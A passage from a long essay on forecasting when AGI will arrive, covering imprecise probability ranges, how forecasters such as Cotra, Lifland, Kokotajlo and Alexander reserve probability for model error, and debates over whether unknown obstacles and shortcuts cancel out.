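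Alexander admitted that he had trouble finding the best version of Cowen's case. The passage he quotes contains a better one. In it, Cowen says that destruction is easier to describe than how a society holds together, so people who argue about the future for long enough talk themselves into pessimism. Like Sempere's point about who looks for arguments, this is a reason to discount the arguments for catastrophe. It could justify lowering an estimate, but not any particular low number, and Cowen didn't give one.

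Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty also gives answers that depend on how people divide up the possibilities. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it 50%, which is the principle of indifference again. His *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* adds that nobody is this ignorant about AI. People know that most technologies don't destroy the world, and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. These facts rule out some numbers but leave many others. In 2023, Alexander gave a 33% chance of human extinction from AI, and a year later he gave a 20% chance of it by 2100.

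### Giving a range

Alexander defends single numbers partly by comparing three coins. One is fair, another has an unknown bias, and the third may instead be some process whose outcomes a stranger has sorted into "heads" and "tails" without saying how. He gives heads 50% each time, just as he gave the same number to the claims about vaccines and monkey blood.

Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, in *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, ask how strongly someone should believe that an unfamiliar, oddly shaped object will land on a side marked A rather than B. A supporter of ranges might say 20% to 80% for the object but 50% for a fair coin, because they think such different situations call for different credences.

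Philosophers call such a range an imprecise credence and define it as a set of probability functions, each of which assigns one number to every claim. A precise credence is a single function. A forecaster with an imprecise credence counts A as at least as likely as B only if every function in her set gives A at least as high a probability as B. If some functions give A the higher probability and others give it to B, she suspends judgement about which is more likely. When she learns something new, she usually updates each function separately by Bayes' rule.

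A forecaster whose credence is a range of 1% to 30% has no single figure that she regards as her real credence. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, stresses that such a range is not a margin of error. If she instead said "10%, but a month of reading might take me to 5% or 20%", she would have a precise credence with low resilience, meaning that new evidence could easily change it.

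The difference between a single probability and a range shows when a little evidence arrives. In DiGiovanni's example, an open letter calling for a pause in AI development goes from 34,000 signatures to 40,000. Someone who gave exactly 50% to the claim that a pause would reduce the risk of extinction should now go slightly above 50%, if the extra signatures are any evidence for it. Someone with a range of 40% to 70% shifts the whole range up slightly, but still can't say whether a pause is more likely to reduce the risk than not.

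DiGiovanni's main reason for using ranges is that a precise number is often arbitrary. In online discussions of AGI timelines, he has advised forecasters who can find no more reason to choose 40 than 50 to include both and everything between them. But he says they should leave out a median of 2060 if they have good reason to think AI is advancing too fast for it. He thinks the range should widen gradually as questions become less like the ones forecasters have had feedback on.

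He gives no formula for this, but a model by the statistician Peter Walley shows how one could work. Suppose something has happened in h out of n similar cases. Add two imaginary cases, and count both as failures for the bottom of the range and both as successes for the top. The range is then

h/(n + 2) to (h + 2)/(n + 2).

Instead of a single number, a forecaster can give a range of probabilities that narrows as past cases accumulate. Under one rule, the width of the range is 2/(n + 2), where n is the number of past cases. With no past cases, the range runs from 0% to 100%. After seven successes in ten cases it is 58% to 75%, and after seventy in a hundred it is about 69% to 71%. For an unknown AI method, the forecaster would first have to decide how many past cases are similar enough to count. If she accepts two, the range is 50 percentage points wide, and if she accepts twenty, it is about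 nine.

### Objections to ranges

One objection to replacing 10% with a range of 1% to 30% is that it replaces one arbitrary number with two. DiGiovanni accepts that the endpoints are arbitrary, and says that people's real beliefs are vaguer than any set of probability functions. He still thinks a range is less arbitrary than a single number.

Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, imagines a friend who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847. Most people would find this silly, and Clifton concludes that they already accept some imprecision, so the only question is how much. But a defender of single numbers can agree that the last six digits are useless and still deny that the friend should give a range. Alexander cites studies in which the second digit was useful: when the best forecasters said 23%, the events happened closer to 23% of the time than 20%.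 DiGiovanni replies that this evidence comes from fields such as geopolitics, and that nobody knows how much of that precision carries over to AGI.

Another objection is that a range may never narrow. Suppose a forecaster starts with a range of 1% to 30% and sees evidence that, under every probability function in her set, is three times as likely if the claim is true. The bottom rises to about 3% and the top to 56%, so the range widens. The evidence triples the odds at both ends, which leaves the odds at the top still 42 times those at the bottom. Such evidence narrows the range only when it is strong enough to push both ends towards 0% or 100%. If her starting range had included every probability above 0% and below 100%, no amount of such evidence would narrow it.

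DiGiovanni accepts that some probability ranges may persist, and warns that research on the easier parts of a question can leave the answer as undecided as before. Using single numbers doesn't remove this problem. If two forecasters start at 1% and 30% and agree about all the evidence, their odds will stay a factor of 42 apart. The imprecise forecaster has the same disagreement among the probability functions in her own set.

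In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that a perfectly rational person never assigns a claim a range of probabilities. Suppose a bookmaker offers someone two bets in succession. The first pays $15 if a claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. The second pays $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Someone with a single probability for the claim will always find at least one bet favorable, since the first is favorable below 60% and the second above 40%. But someone with a range of 10% to 80% could turn down both, because the first has a negative expected value at 80% and the second at 10%.

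DiGiovanni answers that people who use ranges of probabilities can avoid choices certain to leave them worse off. For example, someone who knows she will be offered both bets can compare whole plans, and taking both beats taking neither under every probability function in her range. This works if she makes the plan in advance and sticks to it. Elga's example is more troubling for someone who considers each bet separately, as people usually do with decisions that are years apart.

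### One decision under each view

Suppose a government department can prepare for AGI arriving by an unexpected route before 2036. The preparation would avoid $200 million in losses if that happens and achieve nothing otherwise. An official with a credence of 10% would value the preparation at $20 million, while one with a range of 1% to 30% would value it at anywhere from $2 million to $60 million.

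DiGiovanni's starting point for decisions with probability ranges is maximality, a rule that ranks one option above another only if it has a higher expected value under every probability function in the set. The table shows the average gain or loss from funding the preparation at four costs.

| Cost | Credence of 10% | Range of 1% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Fund (+$19 million) | Fund (+$1 million to +$59 million) |
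| $10 million | Fund (+$10 million) | Undecided (−$8 million to +$50 million) |
| $40 million | Don't fund (−$20 million) | Undecided (−$38 million to +$20 million) |
| $70 million | Don't fund (−$50 million) | Don't fund (−$68 million to −$10 million) |

The officials agree when the preparation is very cheap or very expensive. If it costs between $2 million and $60 million, the official with the range can't say whether funding it is better than not funding it, but she still has to choose. DiGiovanni suggests deciding on other grounds, such as moral duties that don't depend on total consequences.

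She could also add a rule for breaking ties, but different rules lead to different decisions. At a cost of $10 million, she won't fund if she considers only the worst case, since she might lose $8 million on average. If she instead minimises her largest possible regret, she will fund, since by refusing she could miss an average gain of $50 million, while by funding she could lose only $8 million on average.

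In August 2026, an online forum's competition for replies to DiGiovanni's wider argument that people can't tell which actions make the long-term future better drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). Elliott Thornley's winning essay shows that a range can rule out more options than maximality does. Suppose the department could also buy a half-measure that costs $8 million and avoids $100 million in losses. Maximality allows it, because it beats full preparation if the probability is 1% and beats doing nothing if the probability is 30%. But it is never the best of the three. Tossing a coin between full preparation at $10 million and doing nothing would, on average, cost $5 million and avoid the same losses as the half-measure, so it is $3 million better whatever the probability. The official can therefore reject the half-measure, though she still can't choose between the other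 two.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed replacing "undecided" with a degree of preference. One version takes the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges and divides it by the sum of their half-widths. Funding at $10 million has a midpoint of +$21 million and a half-width of $29 million, while doing nothing is always worth zero. The result is 21/29, or about 0.7 in favour of funding, where 1 would mean that funding at least breaks even under every function. At $40 million, the result is about 0.3 against. This gives the official some guidance, but it favours the same option as a single credence of 15.5%, the midpoint of her range, would. If she had chosen 20% as the top of the range instead of 30%, the midpoint would have been 10.5%.

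Narayanan and Kapoor propose that governments address extinction risk by looking for policies that help even if the risk is negligible. An official could apply the same rule here. She would fund the $10 million preparation if it also prevented, say, $12 million of damage from ordinary cyberattacks. Without such a benefit, she would refuse even the $1 million version, which is worth its cost at every probability in the range. To defend that refusal, she would have to say that the probability may well be below 0.5%, which is itself an estimate.

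An official deciding whether to fund a preparation often doesn't need an exact probability. If the preparation costs $10 million and breaks even at a probability of 5%, she only has to judge whether the probability is above or below that. If she can't tell, a best guess of 10% is a reason to fund it, but another competent official could reasonably refuse. A forecaster who publishes a timeline can't rely on a single threshold, because readers will use the timeline for decisions with many different break-even points. Those readers are best served by a single figure and the range of figures that the forecaster finds equally hard to reject.

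## How do published timelines make room for what they have not modelled?

A model of AI timelines turns inputs such as the growth of computing power into a probability for each year. The forecaster then has to decide how far to trust it. Applying the formula for flawed arguments to each year t gives

probability by year t = (1 − w) × the model's figure + w × the figure if the model is wrong,

where w is the chance that the model is wrong. We can call w the forecaster's reserve, because it is the weight she holds back from the model.

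Suppose a model gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2035. A forecaster sets w, her probability that the model is wrong, at 30%, and thinks that in that case the chances are only 10% and 25%. Her figure for 2030 is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%. Her figure for 2035 is about 70%, roughly a fifth lower than the model's, and her median comes about two years later. A sceptic whose model gives 5% by 2035, and who uses the same w and the same 25%, gets 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 25%, or 11%, which is more than double his model's figure.

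| Chance that the model is wrong | Fast model, by 2030 | Fast model, by 2035 | Delay in the fast model's median | Slow model, by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 90% | none | 5% |
| 10% | 46% | 84% | half a year | 7% |
| 30% | 38% | 70% | about two years | 11% |
| 50% | 30% | 58% | three and a half years | 15% |

The reserve has a much larger effect on the late end of the forecast. The fast model reaches 90% in 2035. With a reserve of 30%, the total can't reach 90% until the probability assigned for the case where the model is wrong reaches 67%, even if the model itself is already at 100%. That could take decades. If a forecaster publishes only a median, readers therefore can't see most of the reserve's effect.

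She also has to estimate the 10% and 25% without using the model. Davidson's prior would put them lower, but it leaves out AI progress since 2020, which is still evidence if her model is wrong. Forecasters seldom publish both w and these fallback figures, so readers often have to infer them from the totals.

### A reserve for one kind of error

Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020 is the one Karnofsky relied on. Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with the methods of 2020, using six comparisons with biology. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists the weights:

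- 65% for three versions based on the brain's processing power, which differ in how much experience an AI needs before it can tell whether a change has helped;
- 10% for a version that takes the number of adjustable settings from the size of the human genome;
- 10% for all the computation in the evolution of animals with neurons;
- 5% for the computation in one brain from birth to the age of 32.

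These add up to 90%. Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that all six comparisons greatly underestimate the computation needed.

The model gave about 8% for transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. If the reserve contributes nothing before 2100, removing it would raise these figures to about 9%, 52% and 87%. The reserve covers only errors that would make AI arrive later, so it doesn't allow for a method that needs far less computation than any of the six comparisons suggests.

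Cotra considered other errors, and thought the model's probabilities were too high for the next few years, because of obstacles such as regulation, and too low for the distant future, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then. But her overall view was still close to the model's results, which were about 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050, as she recalled in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022). When she released the *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the estimates were "very much in flux".

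The model's largest error was in one of its inputs, the rate at which algorithms improve. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, in Astral Codex Ten, found that Cotra had been nearly right about spending and the price of computing, but had expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. Together with some smaller errors, that error meant that effective computing, which combines the amount of computing with how efficiently developers use it, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Growing by twelve powers of ten, which is roughly the distance Alexander says the model had to cover, takes about 22 years at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one.

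Cotra told readers that she had spent the least time on algorithms, and that her estimate came mainly from one study of image-recognition programs. Her reserve didn't cover this weakness, however, and the model gave less than 10% to dates as early as today's typical median. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, complained that the model used single values for such inputs instead of ranges. If Cotra had given equal chances to the two growth rates, half of her probability would have followed the faster one, which would have raised the probability of early dates far more than any change to the 10% reserve.

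### When the reserve raises a forecast

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, used a reserve in the opposite direction, to raise the probability of early AGI. Benson-Tilsen thinks that AGI probably needs several more fundamental ideas, and that adding researchers does little to speed these up because each idea builds on the last. In 2023 Benson-Tilsen gave AGI a 3% to 10% chance of arriving within the next 10 to 15 years and a further 40% to 45% chance of arriving in the following 45 years or so, with a median of around 2075. Benson-Tilsen said the first figure would have been lower without some allowance for model uncertainty.

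Benson-Tilsen didn't say how much lower. Suppose the view that ideas are missing implies a 1% chance of AGI on its own, and the total is 5%. If the chance would be 40% if that view is wrong, the reserve, meaning the probability that the view is wrong, is about 10%. If the chance would be only 20%, the reserve is about 21%. A reader who thinks 5% is too low can't tell whether to argue that the view is less certain than Benson-Tilsen believes, or that AGI would come sooner if it is wrong.

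Benson-Tilsen acknowledged that a single probability mixes things the forecaster has some model of with things the forecaster has no model of, such as how many people will be doing original research on AGI in fifteen years. Benson-Tilsen's probabilities were rough guesses that included an unspecified amount for what had not been modelled.

### AI 2027 and its successors

The forecast behind *AI 2027* included an argument that Eli Lifland called "benchmarks and gaps". It estimated when AI would do as well as possible on a set of research-engineering tests, then added time for each known difference between the tests and real work, and more time for differences that nobody had listed. This kind of allowance delays the forecast by some months, but it doesn't cover the possibility that adding up gaps is the wrong way to estimate the date.

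Lifland's own median for a "superhuman coder" was 2030, later than the model's median of December 2028. He chose a later date partly because the model might rest on confused reasoning or omit important factors, and partly because other forecasting methods pointed to later dates.

The *AI 2027* story left such delays out. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the authors wanted it to be as plausible as a story that detailed can be, although any particular detailed story is unlikely. A commenter in a later discussion compared this to planning a project. Someone may need four months for all the steps they can list, but promise the work in six because something usually happens that nobody could have listed as a step.

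The group behind *AI 2027* replaced its model at the end of 2025. The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), partly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. This correction exceeded Lifland's allowance of one to two years. Within months, the forecasts moved back toward earlier dates. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

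In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two more ways of estimating when an Automated Coder will arrive, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's best guesses were that AI doubled programmers' speed, that the gain over working without AI doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean a 20-fold speed-up. The gain, which is the speed-up minus one, would then have to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to May 2028.

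That date is sensitive to the inputs. Kokotajlo treated a speed-up of 1.04 times, the lowest figure from a METR study, as roughly the least that AI could be providing. Starting from that figure, the speed-up would have to double nearly nine times, which would move the date to spring 2030. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which fits surveys of Anthropic's staff after a correction for one unusually strong model, would bring the date forward to November 2027. These are uncertainties within the model, and a forecaster can handle them by giving each input a range. The authors then adjusted the results for what the model leaves out.

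| Forecaster | Adjustment to the model's result for the Automated Coder | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | One month earlier, and slightly more confident | Three methods agreed, as did a comparison with *AI 2027* |
| Lifland | Later, but by less than in 2025 | Unknown mistakes in the model, and possible shortages of training data |
| Halstead | From 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035 | The model felt too confident, and unknown problems could cause delay |

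Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave nearly the same answer, but all three rely on the same model. Each method only sets how capable AI must be to count as an Automated Coder, and the model then calculates when AI will reach that level. If there is a 20% chance that the model is wrong, there is at least a 20% chance that all three answers are wrong. Their agreement is a reason to trust the estimates of how capable AI must be, but only a weak reason to lower the probability set aside for the model being wrong.

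The comparison with *AI 2027* is more independent. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later revised this to about 75%. At that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. This check uses real results, but it assumes that the scenario is right apart from its speed.

Lifland thinks he was right in 2025 to forecast a later date than the model did. He said he made a smaller adjustment this time because he and his colleagues had tested the new model much more thoroughly. Adjusting less for a better-tested model is sensible, but the rule rests on one earlier case, and nobody yet knew when a superhuman coder would arrive.

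Halstead's two pairs of figures imply a reserve of at least about 14%, but they don't determine its exact size. A 14% reserve would explain the drop from 70% to 60% if the Automated Coder couldn't arrive by January 2030 in the cases where the model is wrong. The chance by 2035 in those cases would then be 20%. A 30% reserve gives the same totals if the chances in those cases are 37% by January 2030 and 57% by 2035.

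Halstead was more explicit about the period after the Automated Coder, requiring in a quarter of the simulations that at least six months pass before AI matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Halstead did this because real research has many more steps than the model, and some of them may have to happen one after another. Both numbers are round, but a reader who disagrees with either can change it and rerun the simulations.

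Forecasters don't model much of what they disagree about. In a post by the AI Futures Project, one of Kokotajlo's colleagues attributed the biggest difference between their overall views on the Automated Coder to "vibes". Kokotajlo found it intuitive that progress in coding would lead to the Automated Coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, and the colleague didn't. Such an intuition may reflect real experience, but other people can't check it.

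The group also deliberately leaves government slowdowns out of its forecasts, which now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone estimating when the Automated Coder will actually arrive has to allow for such a slowdown. If Halstead's 60% by January 2030 is right assuming no slowdown, and there is a 20% chance of one long enough to delay the Automated Coder past that date, the overall chance is 48%.

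### What a trend can settle

More data reduces the need to reserve probability for unmodelled possibilities, but only for some inputs. METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half of the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Years of such measurements can show how fast the horizon has been doubling, but not how long it must become for AI to reach the milestone being forecast.

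Suppose the horizon is now 24 working hours and doubles every four months. An Automated Coder would then arrive in about 11 months if it needs a horizon of one working month, or in more than three years if it needs ten working years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the wait for a horizon of ten working years falls to about two years. Past measurements may fit a steady trend and an accelerating one almost equally well. These weaknesses led Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead to look for other methods, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* adds that possibly no finite horizon would be enough.

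The horizon also depends on which tasks people measure and how often the AI must succeed. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a horizon of years to decades on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, if it has to succeed half the time. If it has to succeed 90% of the time, the predicted horizon on the same tasks is more like hours or days. A forecaster who knows both figures exactly still has to decide which one matters for replacing programmers.

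METR's study of Anthropic in November 2026 shows how much a forecaster can learn from good measurements. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It found that since October 2025 the models' combined score on a set of tests had risen by about 29 points a year, up from about 15. That is 1.9 times as fast, though the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other assumptions about how difficult the questions were.

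The next step depended much more on judgement. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI might account for about 80% of the extra speed. Eighty per cent of 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives the estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. If AI accounted for only 40%, the speed-up would be about 1.4-fold. METR also concluded that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, but removed the supporting evidence from the public version.

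Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR is right, a 1.7-fold speed-up would put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. They warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors. More test scores would narrow the range of 1.1 to 2.9 but wouldn't show what caused the rise, and the new forecasts depend most on that cause.

A trend also can't include a method that nobody has used yet. Astral Codex Ten notes that time horizons began to grow faster around 2024, when developers found that models do better if they use more computing power while answering. Someone who had fitted a line to earlier models would have missed this, even with careful measurements. Alexander doesn't think the change was large enough to count as a new kind of AI, but an unknown method could change the trend much more.

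Another year of data may make a forecaster less certain. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected uncertainty to fall on average, but thought it could rise if progress was slower than expected, because the remaining probability would then spread over more years. A forecast is flawed if the forecaster always expects more data to make them less certain.

### Borrowing a reserve from other people

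In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, defining AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He expects AGI later than the trend suggests because of known problems, such as a shortage of computing power from about 2028 and AI's difficulty with learning on the job. He assigns the 25% after 2045 mostly to the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything". He adds that some smart people expect AI to develop like a normal technology, and that he may be giving too much weight to a feeling that nothing dramatic ever happens.

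Alexander divided his probability into quarters and then chose years to fit, so his judgement went into the date 2045 rather than the 25%. We can estimate his reserve by supposing that his ordinary reasoning makes AGI certain before 2045, and that AGI has a 25% chance of arriving by then if that reasoning is wrong. The reserve is then one in three, since a third of the remaining 75% gives his 25% chance that AGI comes after 2045. This is much more than Cotra's 10%. Alexander says plainly what the reserve is for, but not why it should be that size.

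Alexander also says that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project and sides with Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's. Lifland's dates already include an allowance for unknown mistakes. If Lifland sets aside 20% for them and Alexander sets aside another 20% when using Lifland's result, only 64% of the weight is left on the original model. That is right if Alexander is allowing for errors that Lifland didn't, and too cautious if both are allowing for the same ones.

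Toby Ord's essay on broad timelines offers a firmer basis for the reserve. Ord argues that when well-informed people disagree this much, a forecaster with a narrow range must think it very unlikely that those who disagree see things more clearly. He suggests that averaging the distributions of several experts is a reasonable approach. If three forecasters gave AGI by 2035 chances of 80%, 45% and 20%, for example, the average would be about 48%. If the forecaster who gave 80% adopted this average, they would be giving two-thirds of the weight to the possibility that another forecaster is right, and could say where the fallback figures came from.

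Averaging works less well if the forecasters have influenced each other. An average that included both Lifland and Alexander would count Lifland nearly twice. One commenter on Ord's essay, who gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years, described avoiding this double counting by publishing figures close to their own view before deferring to anyone. Averaging also can't account for anything that every forecaster has missed. All three may have left out the same unknown method, in which case their disagreement is about other things.

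Ord's readers also discussed how to explain such a broad timeline to other people. One said that most people seem to find even "between 2030 and 2040" too vague. Ord suggested telling them that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Another reader noted that Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles for superintelligence were 2027 and 2195. A third proposed publishing three or five percentiles instead of a single year, which would help readers see the probability held in reserve. For example, Ord's median for transformative AI was 2038, only eight years after Kokotajlo's for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything, but Ord's 90th percentile was a century away.

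## Do unknown obstacles and unknown shortcuts cancel out?

A forecaster who thinks her model may be wrong still has to decide in which direction. Unforeseen problems would delay AGI, and unforeseen methods would bring it sooner. Some people assume that these effects cancel, so that ignorance widens a forecast without shifting it earlier or later. Others treat ignorance as a reason to expect AGI later.

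### Does more uncertainty mean a later date?

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2021 dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a character called Humbali notices that Yudkowsky expects AGI well before 2050, which was roughly the median in Cotra's biological anchors report. Yudkowsky's probability is therefore concentrated in fewer years than Cotra's, so it has lower entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread. Humbali concludes that if Yudkowsky might be wrong, he should spread his probability more evenly, which would make his median later.

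Yudkowsky replies that this argument would also favor a forecast with a median 50,000 years away, which has even higher entropy. Someone might arrive at that forecast by reasoning that humans have gone at least 50,000 years without building AGI and will probably need about as long again. But it implies only about a 1% chance of AGI in the next thousand years, and Humbali admits that anyone who said this would sound overconfident. A forecaster who becomes less sure when AGI will arrive by spreading probability over more years also becomes more sure that it won't arrive soon.

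Humbali then says that a median about thirty years away represents the most uncertainty anyone can have, and that everyone should move their own median towards it. But that median is just another estimate, and Yudkowsky thinks the reasoning behind it is bad.

A forecaster can also become less certain without changing her median. Suppose her median is ten years until AGI, and she gives an 80% chance that it takes between 5 and 20. She then decides she was too confident and widens that 80% range to between 2.5 and 40 years, keeping the same median. If her probabilities follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that AGI takes more than thirty years rises from 2% to 15%, and the chance that it arrives within three years rises from 1% to 13%.

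Her median changes only if she has some reason to think her errors are mostly in one direction. Yudkowsky, for example, shifts his own predicted dates a little later because events have tended to happen more slowly than he expected.

### Errors that lean one way

Yudkowsky also gives an example of an error that makes forecasts too late. Around 2006, somebody calculated that evolution had used about 10⁴³ operations to produce the human brain, and concluded that AGI was a long way off. But people seldom lose knowledge once they have it, so researchers were very likely to find a method that needed less computation than repeating evolution. This was predictable even though nobody could have been sure then that they would settle on gradient descent, which trains a neural network through many small corrections.

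A forecast can overestimate the computing that human-level AI needs and still predict too early a date. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second, and predicted human-level AI for around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to be that fast. They reached that speed in the early 2000s, but nobody knew how to use it to build human-level AI.

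A character who speaks for Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked, raises a similar difficulty. If Cotra's method might not produce AGI at all, her date isn't an upper limit, so it's unclear how Yudkowsky can call it predictably too late. He concedes that "there's some justice to that." He thinks the biological calculation provides very little evidence about when AGI will arrive, and he expects it sooner for separate reasons.

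In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky defends Cotra's date as a "soft" upper limit, because by the time anyone can afford to build transformative AI in the expensive way she describes, somebody will probably have built it in that way or a cheaper one. On this argument, unknown shortcuts make her dates too late. But Karnofsky and Cotra both adjusted towards later dates as well, partly because they thought the burden of proof lay with people who expect such AI soon. Cotra judged the result to be a reasonable central estimate, neither cautious nor aggressive, and admitted that she reached that judgement by mentally combining many different considerations.

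Cotra assumed that unknown obstacles and unknown shortcuts would roughly cancel out, and so far they haven't. According to Astral Codex Ten, a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer seems plausible, and most discussion now covers dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error, but he also suspected that GPT-3's design, trained with 2021 techniques, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky doubted that a new kind of AI would displace neural networks by 2040, because they had produced most of the breakthroughs for nearly a decade. His doubt has held up so far, since most of the unexpectedly fast progress came from better neural networks.

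### Shortcomings that nobody has named

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, who both work on AI safety, debated how soon AI would be better than people at almost everything. Demski gave about a 60% chance that such AI would exist by 2030, though he admitted that his estimates had swung between years and decades depending on whom he had talked to last. Benson-Tilsen put the chance at about 1% or less. He said that 15% would not have seemed so strange to him, but he could not see what would make anyone go above 50%.

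Demski pointed out that language models had gone from writing like elementary-school pupils in 2018 to writing like graduate students in 2024. Benson-Tilsen asked what justified extending this trend to work that needs new ideas, which the models did badly. He compared this extrapolation to seeing carriages pulled by one horse, then two, four and eight, and predicting that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. People did build far more powerful vehicles, but they had to invent other technologies first. He also thought the models had improved so quickly because they learned from human writing, and that developers had already used up that source of progress.

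Demski agreed that a system that only imitates people can't go far beyond them. But developers had already started training models on people's ratings of their answers in 2022, and in 2024 they added problems whose answers a computer can check. A model trained on ratings can in principle learn to give the best answers people can recognise, even if they couldn't have written them. A model trained on checkable problems can go further. Demski expected more changes like these.

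Benson-Tilsen's own case for later dates resembles Humbali's. He sees little evidence that researchers already have most of the ideas that AGI needs, and argues that someone with so little information should spread their probability out, which means long timelines. But, as with the principle of indifference, the result depends on how they spread it. Spreading it evenly over the next hundred years gives 5% to the next five years, while spreading it evenly over powers of ten, from one year to a thousand, gives 23%. Both figures are far below 60%, so Benson-Tilsen's challenge to Demski is good, but his argument doesn't establish a figure as low as 1%.

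Mateusz Bagiński, who attended a live debate between Benson-Tilsen and Demski, raised the problem of unknown obstacles. Whenever Benson-Tilsen named something that language models couldn't do, Demski suggested a way around it. People who worry about AI safety often hear optimists answer each danger in the same way, and reply that a danger nobody has thought of will still cause a disaster. Bagiński said that Demski should likewise expect language models to have shortcomings that nobody had put into words. To be confident of superintelligence soon, Demski would need an understanding of intelligence that accounted for all of those shortcomings in advance.

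Demski gave two replies. The first was that safety failures and capability failures have different consequences. The first danger people overlook in a superintelligence could kill them, but developers who overlook a shortcoming in capability can keep trying. The second was that developers don't have to overcome every shortcoming themselves. They only need AI good enough to speed up AI research, which can then help with the rest.

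Bagiński later replied in the comments that unlimited retries would work only with enough time, and Demski's 60% was for 2030. The shortcomings might also have a common source, some general reason current AI is limited, in which case new ones could keep appearing as developers fixed the old ones. Demski thought developers might find that source by studying many of its effects, and that each fix would make AI more useful for finding the next. Bagiński still thought this was rather unlikely to work.

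Benson-Tilsen accepted that AI could speed up research, but doubted that it would more than double the speed of the research that leads to AGI. He had in mind ideas that most researchers never have in their lives, and he thought the leading companies were not working on them. Demski replied that many advances are more ordinary. In his experience, careful work on a typical algorithm can make it ten or a hundred times faster. He also thought that AI research had always had more ideas than people could test. A professor's plan might take graduate students thirty years to carry out, and AI that writes code well could reduce that to a few weeks.

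They were partly talking about different things. Faster programming could help a great deal if the missing ideas already exist in papers that nobody has had time to test, but it would help much less if nobody has thought of them yet.

By the end, Demski had lowered his estimate to about 30%, after noticing that major changes in training had come only about once every two years. That left time for one or two more before AI would have to take over much of the work. He also said he would give superintelligence no more than 10% if larger training runs were the only change by 2030. At least two-thirds of the 30% therefore depended on other improvements, including training methods he could not yet describe.

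### Is there a reason to expect another kind of AI soon?

Steve Byrnes doubts language models even more than Benson-Tilsen does, yet expects AGI fairly soon. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he says language models will never become superintelligent, but guesses that AGI is "probably 5–25 years" away because somebody will find a different method. His main evidence is the human brain. The same basic design lets people farm, do science and run companies, and the instructions for building it have to fit into a fairly small genome. He infers that a powerful and fairly simple way of learning exists, although nobody yet knows how it works.

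One objection is that somebody would already have found such a shortcut. Byrnes concedes that people rarely overlook a very profitable breakthrough for years, but says it does happen, as with wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. These examples show that a solution can take a long time to find, but they don't help much in estimating how long the search will take.

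In the comments on Byrnes's essay, Cole Wyeth objected that language models are the only reason people expect AGI so soon. If these models turn out to be a dead end, Wyeth saw no compelling reason to expect a much better method within five or ten years. Neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't discovered how the brain learns.

Another commenter replied that experiments on the scale of a human brain had only recently become affordable. By a rough estimate, a brain performs 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. That much computing cost about $200,000 in 2025, and the commenter expected the price to fall to around $30,000 in five years. The commenter thought this alone justified at most about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years, or about 20% if progress in language models stalled.

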